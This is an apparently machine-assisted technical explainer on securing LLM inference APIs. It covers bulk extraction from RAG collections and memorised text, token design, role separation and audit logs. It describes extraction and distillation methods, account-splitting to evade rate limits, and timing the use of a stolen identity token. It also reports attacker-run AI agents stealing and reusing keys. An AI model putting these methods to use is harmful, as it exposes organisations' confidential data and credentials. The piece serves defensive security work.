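# Access control and audit logging for LLM inference APIs

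## What can be taken through a model endpoint, and by whom

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that answers written prompts with text. Most organisations reach an LLM over a network. They or a supplier run it on servers behind an inference API, an interface that receives prompts from people and other programs and returns the model's answers. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. The model endpoint is the network address where the API accepts prompts.

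Access control determines who may send requests to a model endpoint and what those requests may access. Audit logging records who asked for what and what they received. Database operators have done both for decades, but language models make the job harder because requests and answers are free text, and because a model may have learned, or may be able to look up, far more than any one caller needs. In bulk extraction, a caller with valid permission can extract a large amount of protected material through many requests, each of which looks acceptable on its own.

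### The path of a request

Suppose an employee types a question into a company's internal assistant. The request carries an access token, a credential that shows who is calling and what they may do. It first reaches a gateway, a server that every request must pass through to get to the model. The gateway verifies the token and rejects requests whose token is missing or expired.

Next, the system checks whether the caller may use the model and which documents it may search on the caller's behalf. If it checks only the first, the assistant searches with its own broad permissions, and a junior clerk can receive passages from files the clerk could never open directly.

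In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system then searches a collection for passages that resemble the question and pastes the best few into the prompt. *Re:CAP* (2026), a paper on auditing such searches, calls RAG a standard component of company assistants that draw on proprietary collections, such as internal research and regulatory filings. Many systems add further stages. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how much retrieval systems leak, covers three: a rewriter that rephrases the question to widen the search, a reranker that reorders the results, and a summariser that condenses them.

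The model now receives a single text containing the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt), the fetched documents and the employee's question. It could copy any part of this text into its answer, so a filter checks the answer before the system sends it. One common design compares the answer with the fetched documents and blocks it if the overlap passes a set threshold. Finally, the system records the request and answer in the prompt log, along with who sent the request, when, and which data the system used, and then sends the answer to the employee. This order is safer because a crash between the two steps leaves a log entry for an unsent answer instead of letting an answer go unrecorded.

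### Four kinds of leak

Retrieved documents are the most obvious thing a model endpoint can leak, and a user can expose them without meaning to. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a routine question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details of an identifiable patient because the search had retrieved that patient's file.

A model can also output text that it memorised. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and encodes some passages in them closely enough for the model to reproduce. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and often private dataset, can do the same. Document permissions don't prevent this, because the model reproduces the text without searching any documents.

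System prompts, the hidden instructions given to a model, are a less valuable target, though companies put real work into them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which commercial applications frequently leaked their system prompts through inconsistent filtering. A system prompt is usually a few pages at most, so a single response can contain all of it and limits on volume do little to protect it. An operator does better to keep secrets out of the prompt.

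The last kind of leak is the model's abilities. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies do it quite legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models; the trouble starts when an outsider does it without permission. Zhao and colleagues' survey sets out the procedure formally. The outsider sends N prompts x₁ … x_N to the target model M, stores each answer M(xᵢ), and trains a new model M′ to make the total discrepancy

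Σ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ))

as small as possible, where L measures how far the two answers differ. The target's weights never leave the server, and Zhao and colleagues consider full recovery of the weights impractical for models with billions of parameters. What the outsider gets is a working imitation. They also note public allegations that some AI developers have built competitive models this way, with the specifics in dispute. No single answer in such a collection need contain anything confidential at all.

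### How much memorised text comes out, and what it costs

People began to take training data extraction seriously in 2023, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent $200 on queries to the model then behind ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They counted only exact matches of at least 50 consecutive text tokens (the units, often parts of words, in which a model reads and writes text), and they estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as much. Their method was specific to that model and worked on no other production model they tried, so the cost figure is now only of historical interest.

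*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent numbers, from attempts in August and September 2025 to recover thirteen books from four commercial models. The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Their most productive runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave the following results.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Continuation requests | Approximate cost |
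|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

The request counts and costs exclude the preliminary attempts needed to get a model started, which numbered 258 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Settings differed between models, so the table does not rank the four. Most of the team's runs recovered 10% of a book or less. Even these rates are a poor guide to ordinary text, because the team mostly picked books that earlier work had found were heavily memorised by another model. A novel published after the models' training yielded nothing, as expected. However, even the 4.0% recovery came to about 3,200 words. All four models are old, and Ahmed and colleagues did not test their successors. The scale of the effort is the part of the finding most likely to last. Including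 the preliminary attempts, the runs in the table took between about 50 and about 5,200 requests each, which a script can send unattended, and the continuation requests cost $120 at most.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and warns that these are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures. Such averages are unsuitable for personal data because, according to Zhao and colleagues, models disproportionately memorise rare and unusually formatted text, which includes email addresses and phone numbers.

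*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models will reproduce text they never trained on if the prompt already contains it, at essentially the same rate as text they did train on, so a sound test needs a matched set of passages from outside the training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), which measures the effort needed to extract text through APIs, found that some passages from outside the training data were easy to elicit from both fine-tuned and pre-trained models. It also found that extraction tends to take less effort with larger models. A firm that finds its own confidential paragraph in an answer should first check whether the caller had pasted it in.

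### How much comes out of a document collection

Retrieval systems leak differently, because each query exposes a fixed number of documents. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the system returned 5 documents per query and the attacker had 200 queries, so an attack could extract at most 1,000 documents. The best of six known methods extracted 883 (88.3% of that maximum), or about 0.15% of the 577,401 corporate emails in the collection.

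The results also swung wildly. With a different model behind the same email collection, the winning method dropped to 6.8% and a rival method got 64.4%. The researchers found that a simple product explains most of the variation:

leakage ≈ (share of queries that make the model copy) × (share of possible fetches that bring up a new document)

For the best result, the two factors were 100% and 88.4%. The first depends mainly on the model. Across the models tested, those that followed instructions better also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58), which is a problem because instruction-following is much of what a firm pays for. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. When explicitly asked to copy the fetched text, the closed commercial models in its tests reproduced more of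 it than the open ones did.

In a longer run, Zhang and colleagues' strongest method covered 30.4% of a collection after 500 queries, 47.0% after 1,000, 72.9% after 3,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last thousand queries added only 1.5 percentage points because nearly all the documents they returned were repeats. The paper does not name the collection, but it must have been small. Five hundred queries can fetch at most 2,500 documents, so if those were 30.4% of the collection, it held at most about 8,200. Only two of the paper's four collections are that small, with 3,633 and 5,183 documents.

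### Three actors

*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, attributes leakage to external exposure, failures of internal access control, or both. At a model endpoint, it helps to consider who is sending the requests, because the same requests leave different traces depending on the sender.

An insider is a person or program that holds valid access inside the organisation and misuses it. The gateway and the permission check both correctly let the insider through. Insiders know which documents are worth having, and their questions resemble the ones they ask for their real work. However, every log entry for their requests carries their name.

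A thief can copy a user's access token, for example from a laptop or from code that a colleague published by mistake. If the gateway verifies only possession of the token, it can't distinguish the thief from the victim. But the thief rarely knows the victim's habits and has to finish before the token expires or someone revokes it, and the resulting haste is visible in the log.

Someone who operates many accounts divides the work among them so that no single account does much. This is the natural way to distil a publicly sold model, because opening another account is easy. An attacker who has stolen a batch of employees' credentials can do the same inside a firm. In both cases, the evidence is in what the accounts have in common.

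### A harm that lies in the sum

A hypothetical firm has 2,000 staff and an assistant that searches 100,000 confidential documents and fetches 5 per query. A typical employee sends 40 queries a day. We assume for now that every employee may query the whole collection.

The typical employee's queries then retrieve at most 200 documents a day, or 0.2% of the collection. Fetching all 100,000 documents would take at least 20,000 queries. An insider sending 40 queries a day would need 500 working days, or about two years, while a script sending one query a second would finish in five and a half hours. The script would add only a quarter to the firm's normal daily traffic of 80,000 queries.

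These are minimums because they assume that no document comes up twice. If the curve from Zhang and colleagues' long run held for a collection this size, which nobody has shown, extracting 30% of the documents would take roughly 10,000 to 14,000 queries and extracting 84% would take 116,000 to 165,000. A thief who wants the whole collection would need far more queries to get the last documents, but one who wants only the files on a single merger may finish in an afternoon.

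Checking each request for malicious intent catches crude extraction attempts but can miss ordinary-looking questions. When Zhang and colleagues put a detector in front of one retrieval system to judge the intent behind each query, five of the six existing methods fell below 1% of the possible maximum and the sixth fell to 2%, because their requests openly demanded copies. But Qi and colleagues point out that such a detector assumes malicious intent is visible in the text of the query. In their tests, it blocked most attack queries, except those from the one method that asked ordinary-looking questions. That method got paraphrases where the others got verbatim text, so less leaked, but a paraphrase of a merger plan is still valuable to an attacker.

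A check limited to a single request cannot distinguish a legitimate question from the same question asked as part of an extraction attack, and better detectors will not change this. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) defines an attack as a sequence of queries within a budget. The loss is the number of distinct documents exposed across the whole sequence, but the check can use only the current request, its caller and the documents that request exposes. If an analyst may ask for last year's supplier contracts, the check must also allow the same question from the same account when it is query number 7,000 in a sweep of the archive, because its inputs are identical in both cases.

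Making the check stricter hinders honest users as well as attackers. Qi and colleagues tested a rule that withholds documents that aren't similar enough to the query. At strict settings, it reduced what nearly every attack could retrieve to almost nothing, but it also made the search miss much of what honest users needed.

To tell the two apart, a control has to keep some information between requests, such as a running count or a list of the documents an account has already retrieved. The simplest example is a rate limit, which caps requests or text tokens per unit of time. But a running count has to be tied to a particular user or account. If one person directs 500 of the invented firm's accounts to send 40 queries each, a normal day's number, with no overlap between them, the accounts retrieve the entire collection by evening while each account's count looks normal.

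## Short-lived access tokens tied to a caller

A usage count is only useful if it is attributed to the right caller, and a static API key, the most familiar credential for a model endpoint, is poor evidence of who the caller is. The key is a long random string that the provider creates once and the customer's software sends with every request. It works for anyone who has a copy until somebody revokes it. Several people and programs often share one key, and then the log shows which company sent a request but not which person or program.

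### What happens to leaked keys

Keys often leak because people store them with their code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new ones in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). Of the credentials GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting the line that contains a key doesn't fix the leak, because Git, which tracks changes to the code, keeps every earlier version.

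Coding assistants are another source of leaked secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores the commands a developer has permanently approved in a settings file, and the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of that file. Keys for AI models were among the most common, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*.

Attackers now use AI agents to search for such leaks. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes agents that look through GitHub for the secrets applications use to sign in. One agent found such a secret, signed in to Microsoft's identity service as the application, and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for passwords and keys, five minutes after it started searching. Some of its requests failed because it used the wrong API version,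 but it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

The five-minute figure is a single observation, not an average, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos en cinco* (2026). Help Net Security links the case to ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) gives a longer time for some ARTEX intrusions, under three hours from first targeting to privileged access.

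Thieves also want model access for its own sake. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes planting fake Amazon credentials on decoy servers. One operator stole 53 of them over six days and tried each one within ten seconds on the cheapest generative model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon observed ARTEX agents taking keys from exposed AI applications, checking that they worked, and pooling them to pay for the model queries used in further thefts. Red Sky Alliance describes a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers, and notes that a call made with a stolen but valid identity looks like legitimate use at the API level.

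### Issuing and checking an access token

Short-lived access tokens are an alternative to permanent credentials. A caller first proves its identity to an issuer, a server that the gateway trusts. An employee might do this with a password and a hardware security key. The issuer then creates an access token containing the caller's identity, its permissions and an expiry time, and signs the token with a private key. The gateway has the matching public key, so it can check the signature without contacting the issuer.

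Many issuers use a format called JSON Web Token (JWT). It has a header that names the signing algorithm and key, a set of fields called claims, and the signature. For a clerk at the hypothetical firm with 2,000 staff, the claims might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "firm-login",
  "sub": "employee-0417",
  "aud": "assistant-endpoint",
  "scope": "model:query",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "jti": "b81f-2c7e",
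  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the caller's public key" }
}
```

The two times count seconds since the start of 1970, so this access token is valid from 09:00 to 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The `jti` claim is the token's unique ID. Anyone who obtains the token can read these claims, but altering any of them invalidates the signature. The gateway checks each claim, and skipping any check lets through some requests that it should reject.

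| Claim | What the gateway checks | What gets in if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | It trusts this issuer, and the issuer's key produced the signature | Access tokens that an attacker wrote and signed |
| `aud` (audience) | The access token is for this endpoint | One issued for the firm's holiday-booking site |
| `sub` (subject) | The account is still active | Someone who left this morning |
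| `scope` | It covers the requested action | A caller with query permission who changes the model's settings |
| `exp` (expiry) | The time has not passed | Old copies |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | The caller holds the private key that matches this hash | Fresh copies |

The gateway should also accept only signing algorithms on its own fixed list. Some early JWT libraries accepted unsigned tokens if the token's header gave the algorithm as "none".

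### Programs without passwords

A nightly indexing job has no user present to enter a password, and storing one for it recreates the static key. Workload identity avoids this by using information the surrounding system already has about a running program. In SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, a helper process on each machine uses the operating system or cluster manager to identify the calling program. It might check the program's user ID and the software image it started from. If these match a registered entry, the helper gives the program a short-lived signed document with a name such as `invented-firm/assistant/indexer`, and the program needs no secret of its own to get it. Large clouds and code-building services issue similar documents, which are called identity tokens when they are JWTs.

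A model provider won't accept the firm's identity token on inference requests, so the program must exchange it for an access token to the provider's API. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines this exchange. The program posts its identity token to the provider's exchange address, and the provider verifies it against rules the customer set up earlier and returns the access token. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* uses this standard. Anthropic's version uses an older one, RFC 7523, with much the same result.

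The customer's rules must be specific enough to exclude other users of the same identity issuer. In an example from OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, a job running on GitHub presents an identity token whose subject names its project and branch. GitHub's issuer signs identity tokens for every project on the site, so a rule that checked only the issuer and audience would admit other people's projects. The example's rule therefore also requires a particular project and its main branch. OpenAI issues an access token only if exactly one active rule matches in full. The same problem arises when Anthropic's Claude agents identify themselves to a customer's systems, and Anthropic tells administrators to check that the subject belongs to their own organisation.

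By late 2026, several services accepted short-lived access tokens tied to a caller. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* announces support for federation on all Claude API endpoints, and its *Workload Identity Federation* gives the settings. OpenRouter, an intermediary through which customers call models, offers federation to its business customers, as described in its *Workload identity federation*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents an intermediate option in which customers generate temporary API keys from their AWS credentials.

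| Service | What the workload presents | Life of what it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude API | Identity token from a cloud, GitHub, Kubernetes, SPIFFE or similar | 1 minute to 24 hours, 1 hour by default |
| OpenAI API | Similar identity tokens, or a certificate | Short; one hour in OpenAI's example |
| OpenRouter | Identity token from the customer's provider | Short |
| AWS, Claude Platform | AWS credentials | 12 hours by default |

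Microsoft, for its part, recommends managed identities on Azure, which let applications sign in without a developer storing any credential in the code.

A firm that sets up federation may gain nothing if a forgotten API key remains in a program's settings, because Anthropic's client software checks for an API key first and uses it without warning. OpenAI's coding agent Codex does the opposite and uses federation whenever it is configured. Federation also doesn't narrow a caller's access by default. Anthropic's access tokens, for example, give the same access as an API key for the same workspace unless someone restricts them.

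### How much expiry saves

If a thief copies the clerk's access token at 09:30, halfway through its life, the token works for another 30 minutes. A 90-day key copied halfway through its life works for another 45 days.

The difference in documents is much smaller. At one query a second and 5 documents per query, the thief with the access token could retrieve at most 9,000 documents in 30 minutes, or 9% of the firm's 100,000. The thief with the 90-day key could retrieve all of them the same day and would have little use for the remaining time. At 12 queries a second, even the thief with the access token could retrieve the whole collection before 10:00. These figures again ignore repeats. Expiry limits how long a thief can work, so the firm needs a separate cap on how many documents anyone can retrieve in that time.

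Expiry protects best against slow leaks. An access token that ends up in public code or an old backup will usually have expired before anyone finds it. Expiry protects much less against a thief who is watching when the token leaks, since hrbrmstr's thief needed only ten seconds.

It also fails when the thief takes whatever the caller uses to obtain access tokens. In Microsoft's five-minute case, the agent had found an application's sign-in secret, which it could use to keep requesting new access tokens until someone revoked the secret. Help Net Security's *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (2026) reports that in a second incident that November, attackers stole credentials from a Microsoft gateway product that often has to hold credentials for the services behind it. The secrets at risk included similar ones that applications use with identity providers.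 Microsoft fixed the vulnerability within a day of identifying it, but the stolen credentials stayed valid, so customers had to replace them.

Identity tokens are worth stealing too. Anthropic sets the life of a new access token at

min(L, 2R), but never less than 60 seconds,

where L is the limit in the customer's rule and R is the time left on the identity token. Suppose both are 60 minutes when a thief copies the identity token. The thief does best to wait 30 minutes before exchanging it. R is then 30 minutes, the new access token lasts 60, and the theft is good for 90 minutes in total. Defakto's *Tutorial* on Anthropic's system mentions an option that accepts each identity token only once, which makes a copy worthless if the real program has already exchanged the original. OpenAI's rule is stricter on lifetime: according to Defakto's *Tutorial* on that system, the access token never outlives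 the identity token.

If every token expired after five minutes and all 2,000 employees were active, the issuer would have to handle 24,000 renewals an hour, and an outage at the issuer would lock everyone out within five minutes. Anthropic's client software reduces this risk a little by first trying to renew two minutes before expiry and treating failure as an error only in the last 30 seconds, so it can tolerate an interruption of about 90 seconds.

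### Renewal and early revocation

Employees would not tolerate signing in every hour, so an issuer can give their software a refresh credential, which the software sends only to the issuer in exchange for a new access token. A refresh credential may last for days, which makes it much more valuable to a thief than an access token. A careful issuer replaces it at every use. If an old one is used again, two parties probably hold copies, and the issuer cancels every credential that came from the same sign-in. OpenAI's federation does not use refresh credentials for workloads, so the program must present a valid identity token or certificate each time it requests an access token.

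Cancelling an access token early is awkward because the gateway checks signatures itself, and a cancelled token's signature is still valid. The gateway could check every request with the issuer, but this adds delay and makes every query depend on the issuer. The issuer can instead send the gateway a list of cancelled serial numbers, which adds less overhead. The list stays short because entries can drop off once their tokens expire.

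The firm often won't know which access tokens the thief has. It can then reject every access token issued to employee-0417 before a cutoff such as 09:42 and have the employee sign in again. It must revoke the refresh credential first, or the thief can use it to get an access token issued after the cutoff.

### Tying the access token to a key

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. RFC 9449, a 2023 standard usually called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), ties each token to a key held by the caller. The caller's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests an access token, it proves that it has the private key, and the issuer puts a hash of the public key (a short fingerprint computed from it) in the token's `cnf` claim.

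With each request, the software sends the access token and a small proof signed with the private key. The proof contains the address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token. The gateway checks that the proof is recent, that it matches the request and the access token, and that the public key that verifies its signature matches `cnf`. Someone who has copied only the access token can't produce a valid proof.

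A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, which contains the prompt. This matters more for model endpoints than for most services because prompts to a model endpoint typically all go to the same address in the same type of request. An attacker who captures an access token and a recent proof could therefore send them with a different prompt. To prevent reuse, the gateway has to store the unique IDs of recent proofs and reject repeats.

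RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS to tie an access token to its caller. In a normal encrypted web connection, only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the caller also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The access token contains a hash of the caller's certificate and works only over connections that use that certificate. Mutual TLS is harder to run because many firms end the encrypted connection at a load balancer in front of the gateway, and the load balancer then has to pass on the certificate details in a way that outsiders can't fake.

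Model providers have adopted short-lived access tokens more readily than tokens bound to a caller. Under Anthropic's instructions, the client sends the access token by itself, so anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires. OpenAI's certificate option requires the access token plus "an accepted client certificate", which sounds looser than RFC 8705's requirement of one particular certificate. A firm that wants strict binding can enforce it at its own gateway and let only the gateway hold the provider's access token.

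Binding stops a thief from using the credential elsewhere. Malicious software on the clerk's laptop can still use the credential there, even if the private key is stored in a chip that never releases it, because the software can send the chip data to sign.

### Agents that act for someone else

Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to summarise some contracts. If the agent searches under its own identity, the log shows only the agent, and the agent's permissions apply instead of the clerk's. If the agent uses the clerk's access token, the correct permissions apply, but the log records the agent's 400 searches as the clerk's, even though the clerk made only one request.

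Token exchange offers a way to record both. The agent sends the issuer the clerk's access token and its own identity token, and asks for a new access token that covers only this job. The issuer checks that the agent may act for the clerk, and returns claims like these:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-0417",
  "act": { "sub": "contract-agent" },
  "aud": "document-search",
  "scope": "documents:read",
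  "exp": 1796116500
}
```

The search system can now allow only documents that both the clerk and the agent may open, and it logs both names. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the issuer can nest one `act` claim inside another to record the whole chain of delegation.

The model providers' federation doesn't do this by itself, because, as Molleti notes in *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, it identifies the workload and not the user behind it. Anthropic's access tokens act for a service account, a named identity for a program. If the whole firm uses the assistant through one service account, Anthropic sees one caller, and only the firm's own gateway can connect a query to employee-0417.

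### Reasoning that goes back and forth

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some providers give this reasoning to the client only in encrypted form. The client stores it, as it does a credential, and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it without the provider having to store the conversation.

The client can't read the encrypted text, but the provider's server can. If the server decrypts it for any account that sends it, a different account could submit it in a new conversation and try to get the model to repeat the reasoning in plain text. That reasoning would be useful for distillation because the intermediate steps can teach a new model more than the answers alone. Neither account's log would show the whole operation, since the work would be split between them.

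Authenticated encryption can prevent such transfers. The server binds the encrypted reasoning to the account, the conversation and an expiry time, and decryption fails unless all of them match. The server must take the account from the verified access token, because a client could put any account name in the request. This binding also means that a customer who moves a conversation to a backup account loses the reasoning. It doesn't stop the original account from trying to get the model to reveal the reasoning within the same conversation. The server should also check on every request that the reference numbers of uploaded files and saved conversations belong to the caller.

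### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

Insiders pass all of these checks, but binding tokens to a caller makes it harder for them to blame misuse on a stolen password, which may deter some of them.

Resellers are a problem mainly for model providers. A reseller may know its own customers well, but if it calls the provider under a single identity, the provider sees all their requests as coming from one customer. The provider can ask for a label that identifies each end user, but it has to trust the reseller to fill in the label honestly.

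An issuer can also be wrong about who someone is. Its signature shows that the caller controls a certain account, but whoever opened the account may have lied about their identity. One of the ARTEX campaigns that Amazon uncovered used live deepfake video to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, and model providers often require far less proof than those exchanges to open an account. With programs, an attacker can exploit whatever the access rules trust. In OpenAI's example, anyone who can get code onto the main branch can run a job that receives a genuine access token. Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider behind it. Someone who takes over the firm's own identity provider can sign in as any employee, and the prompt log will record that employee's name.

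## Separating the roles of querying, updating and auditing

A verified access token identifies the caller, but the firm still has to decide what each caller may do. The hypothetical firm with 2,000 staff needs at least three roles: query, for sending prompts; update, for changing the model, its instructions, its documents and its settings; and audit, for reading the logs. An administrator with all three could instruct the assistant to quote documents in full, collect them through ordinary questions, and then check the logs to see whether the questions stood out.

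### Least privilege and separation of duties

The principle of least privilege goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder advised in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from accidents and theft, and leaves fewer programs to examine after misuse. They also recommended locks that need two keys, as on a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, deceiving or corrupting one of them isn't enough to open the lock.

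Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, took the idea from bookkeeping. One employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so a false invoice has no matching delivery record. Least privilege alone wouldn't require this split, because a clerk assigned all three tasks would need all three permissions.

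*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers least privilege in control AC-6 and separation of duties in AC-5. Under AC-5, the people who administer access control should not also administer auditing. AU-9 covers protection of the logs. These controls apply to computer systems in general, and NIST has proposed versions for AI systems, including one for organisations that adapt and use LLM assistants.

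### Holding two roles and using two roles

At the example firm, nobody may hold both the update and audit roles, because the auditors have to check the people who change the system. The software that assigns roles can enforce this by refusing either role to anyone who already has the other.

Such a ban can't cover every pair of roles, because engineers also use the assistant for ordinary work. Two engineers who check each other's changes both need the update role. For them, the firm restricts what one person may do on a single task. Ana and Ben may approve each other's changes, but neither may approve their own. Similarly, an auditor may hold the query role but may not review their own queries.

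Security researchers call this dynamic separation of duty. It requires the system to track who wrote each change as well as who holds each role. Nash and Poland described a commercial policy of this type that firms could implement efficiently, although mechanisms based on the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce it on their own.

AI agents make it harder to check that different people wrote and approved a change. If Ana's coding agent writes a change and Ana approves it, she has done both jobs. An access token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for lets the system compare that person with the approver. A change submitted by a service account needs a named human author for the same reason.

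### A permission table for the firm

| Action | Query role | Update role | Audit role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Yes | To a test copy only | No |
| Change system instructions | No | With a second person's approval | No |
| Change the document index | No | With approval, but not who may open a document | No |
| Replace the model | No | With approval | No |
| Change limits | No | Lower freely; raise with the security team's approval | No |
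| Switch logging off | No | No | No |
| Read log metadata | Own daily totals | Errors and timings, without names | Yes |
| Read prompt text | No | No | For an open case, within a daily cap |

Engineers can test most changes by sending prompts to a test copy with invented documents. For everyday work, they sign in with the query role, so their prompts count against their own limits. NIST likewise recommends that people with access to security functions use ordinary accounts for other work. When a fault appears only with real documents, the employee who found it can reproduce it while an engineer watches.

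When an auditor investigates a suspicious query, the stored answer is better evidence than the answer to a repeated query. The repeat would run with the auditor's document permissions and could fetch different passages.

The nightly indexing job adds and removes documents without approval, because nobody could approve every edited file. Engineers change how the job works, such as which folders it covers. A document's owner decides who may open it, and the job copies that decision into the index. An engineer who could edit the copied permissions could give an accomplice who holds only the query role access to the merger files.

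Replacing the model needs approval because a different model can leak far more from the same documents, even when nobody's permissions change. Zhang and colleagues showed this in their experiments.

Raising a limit makes bulk extraction easier, so someone outside the engineering team should approve it. Engineers should be able to lower a limit without outside approval, since this causes inconvenience at worst and they may have to do it quickly when the system is overloaded.

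Employees can see their own daily query totals because they may recognise a theft before anyone else does. For example, a clerk who sent 30 queries yesterday will notice a total of 3,100. NIST recommends telling users when they last signed in for the same reason.

### Control over logging

If someone with the update role could also switch off logging, they could stop the log, change the instructions, take the documents, restore everything and restart the log. NIST warns that privileged users under audit may inhibit the audit or alter its records. Auditors shouldn't be able to switch off logging either, because the log also covers what they read.

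The firm therefore needs a fourth role, a logging administrator, who configures the log but can't read prompt text or change the assistant. Switching logging off requires a second person's approval. NIST has a similar control for moving or deleting audit records.

Even without the switch that turns off logging, engineers in the update role can keep requests or answers out of the log if they can change the gateway's code. They could delete the lines that write log entries, send some requests to the model by another route, or store only the first 100 characters of each answer. A separate service run by the logging administrators should write the full entry before releasing the answer, and the model should accept requests only through this service.

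The firm can also compare the log with its model supplier's bill. If the log shows 80,000 queries for a day and the supplier charged for 80,600, 600 requests went unrecorded and could have exposed up to 3,000 documents. An append-only log makes later changes noticeable, but it can't recover entries the system never wrote.

### The audit role as a route for extraction

On a normal day, the firm's 80,000 queries fetch up to 400,000 passages, including repeats. If the prompt log keeps those passages or the answers that quote them, an auditor with unrestricted search can read material from the merger files in other people's queries, without permission to open the files. A rate limit on the model endpoint doesn't prevent this, because the auditor sends no prompts. Auditors also know better than other users what looks suspicious, so they may be better able to avoid detection.

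Auditors can do much of their work with metadata alone. An auditor who needs to read the text should open a numbered case that names an account and a period, and a second auditor should approve it. A cap of 40 entries a day would limit exposure to 200 documents, the same number that a typical employee's own queries expose. A cap of 500 would allow up to 2,500. Auditors also need only read access, which NIST recommends because it prevents them from deleting records to hide misuse.

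Each time an auditor opens log entries, the system records the auditor's name, the case, the time and which entries were opened. Someone outside the audit team, perhaps the firm's data protection officer, reviews these records. They contain no prompt text, so the reviewer doesn't gain access to users' conversations.

### Two-person approval and the change to Grok

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company had reversed the change by the time it published the statement, according to Bloomberg Law's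 *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI did not name anyone or explain how the change got past the review. One of Grok's replies blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who did it. The statement supports only a narrow conclusion: xAI had a review process, and at least one person could change the live prompt without going through it.

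A similar incident had occurred three months earlier, when Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). Users noticed the instruction because they could read the prompt. The Decoder (2025) also connects the two incidents.

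After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Only the checks would prevent a repeat. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change after it is live, and publication helps only if the published text is what the model receives.

The reports describe political replies, not leaked data, but the same kind of access at the example firm could make data extraction much easier. Someone with that access could instruct the model to quote every fetched passage word for word. This would raise the share of queries that make the model copy fetched text, one of the two factors in Zhang and colleagues' formula for leakage.

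Two-person approval works best when the live system enforces it:

1. Ana submits new instructions, and the system stores the exact text with its hash.
2. The system picks Ben as the approver and shows him what has changed, along with the assistant's answers to a fixed set of test questions.
3. Ben signs an approval of that hash.
4. A deployment program recomputes the hash, checks Ben's signature and confirms that Ben is not Ana.
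5. The program installs the text.

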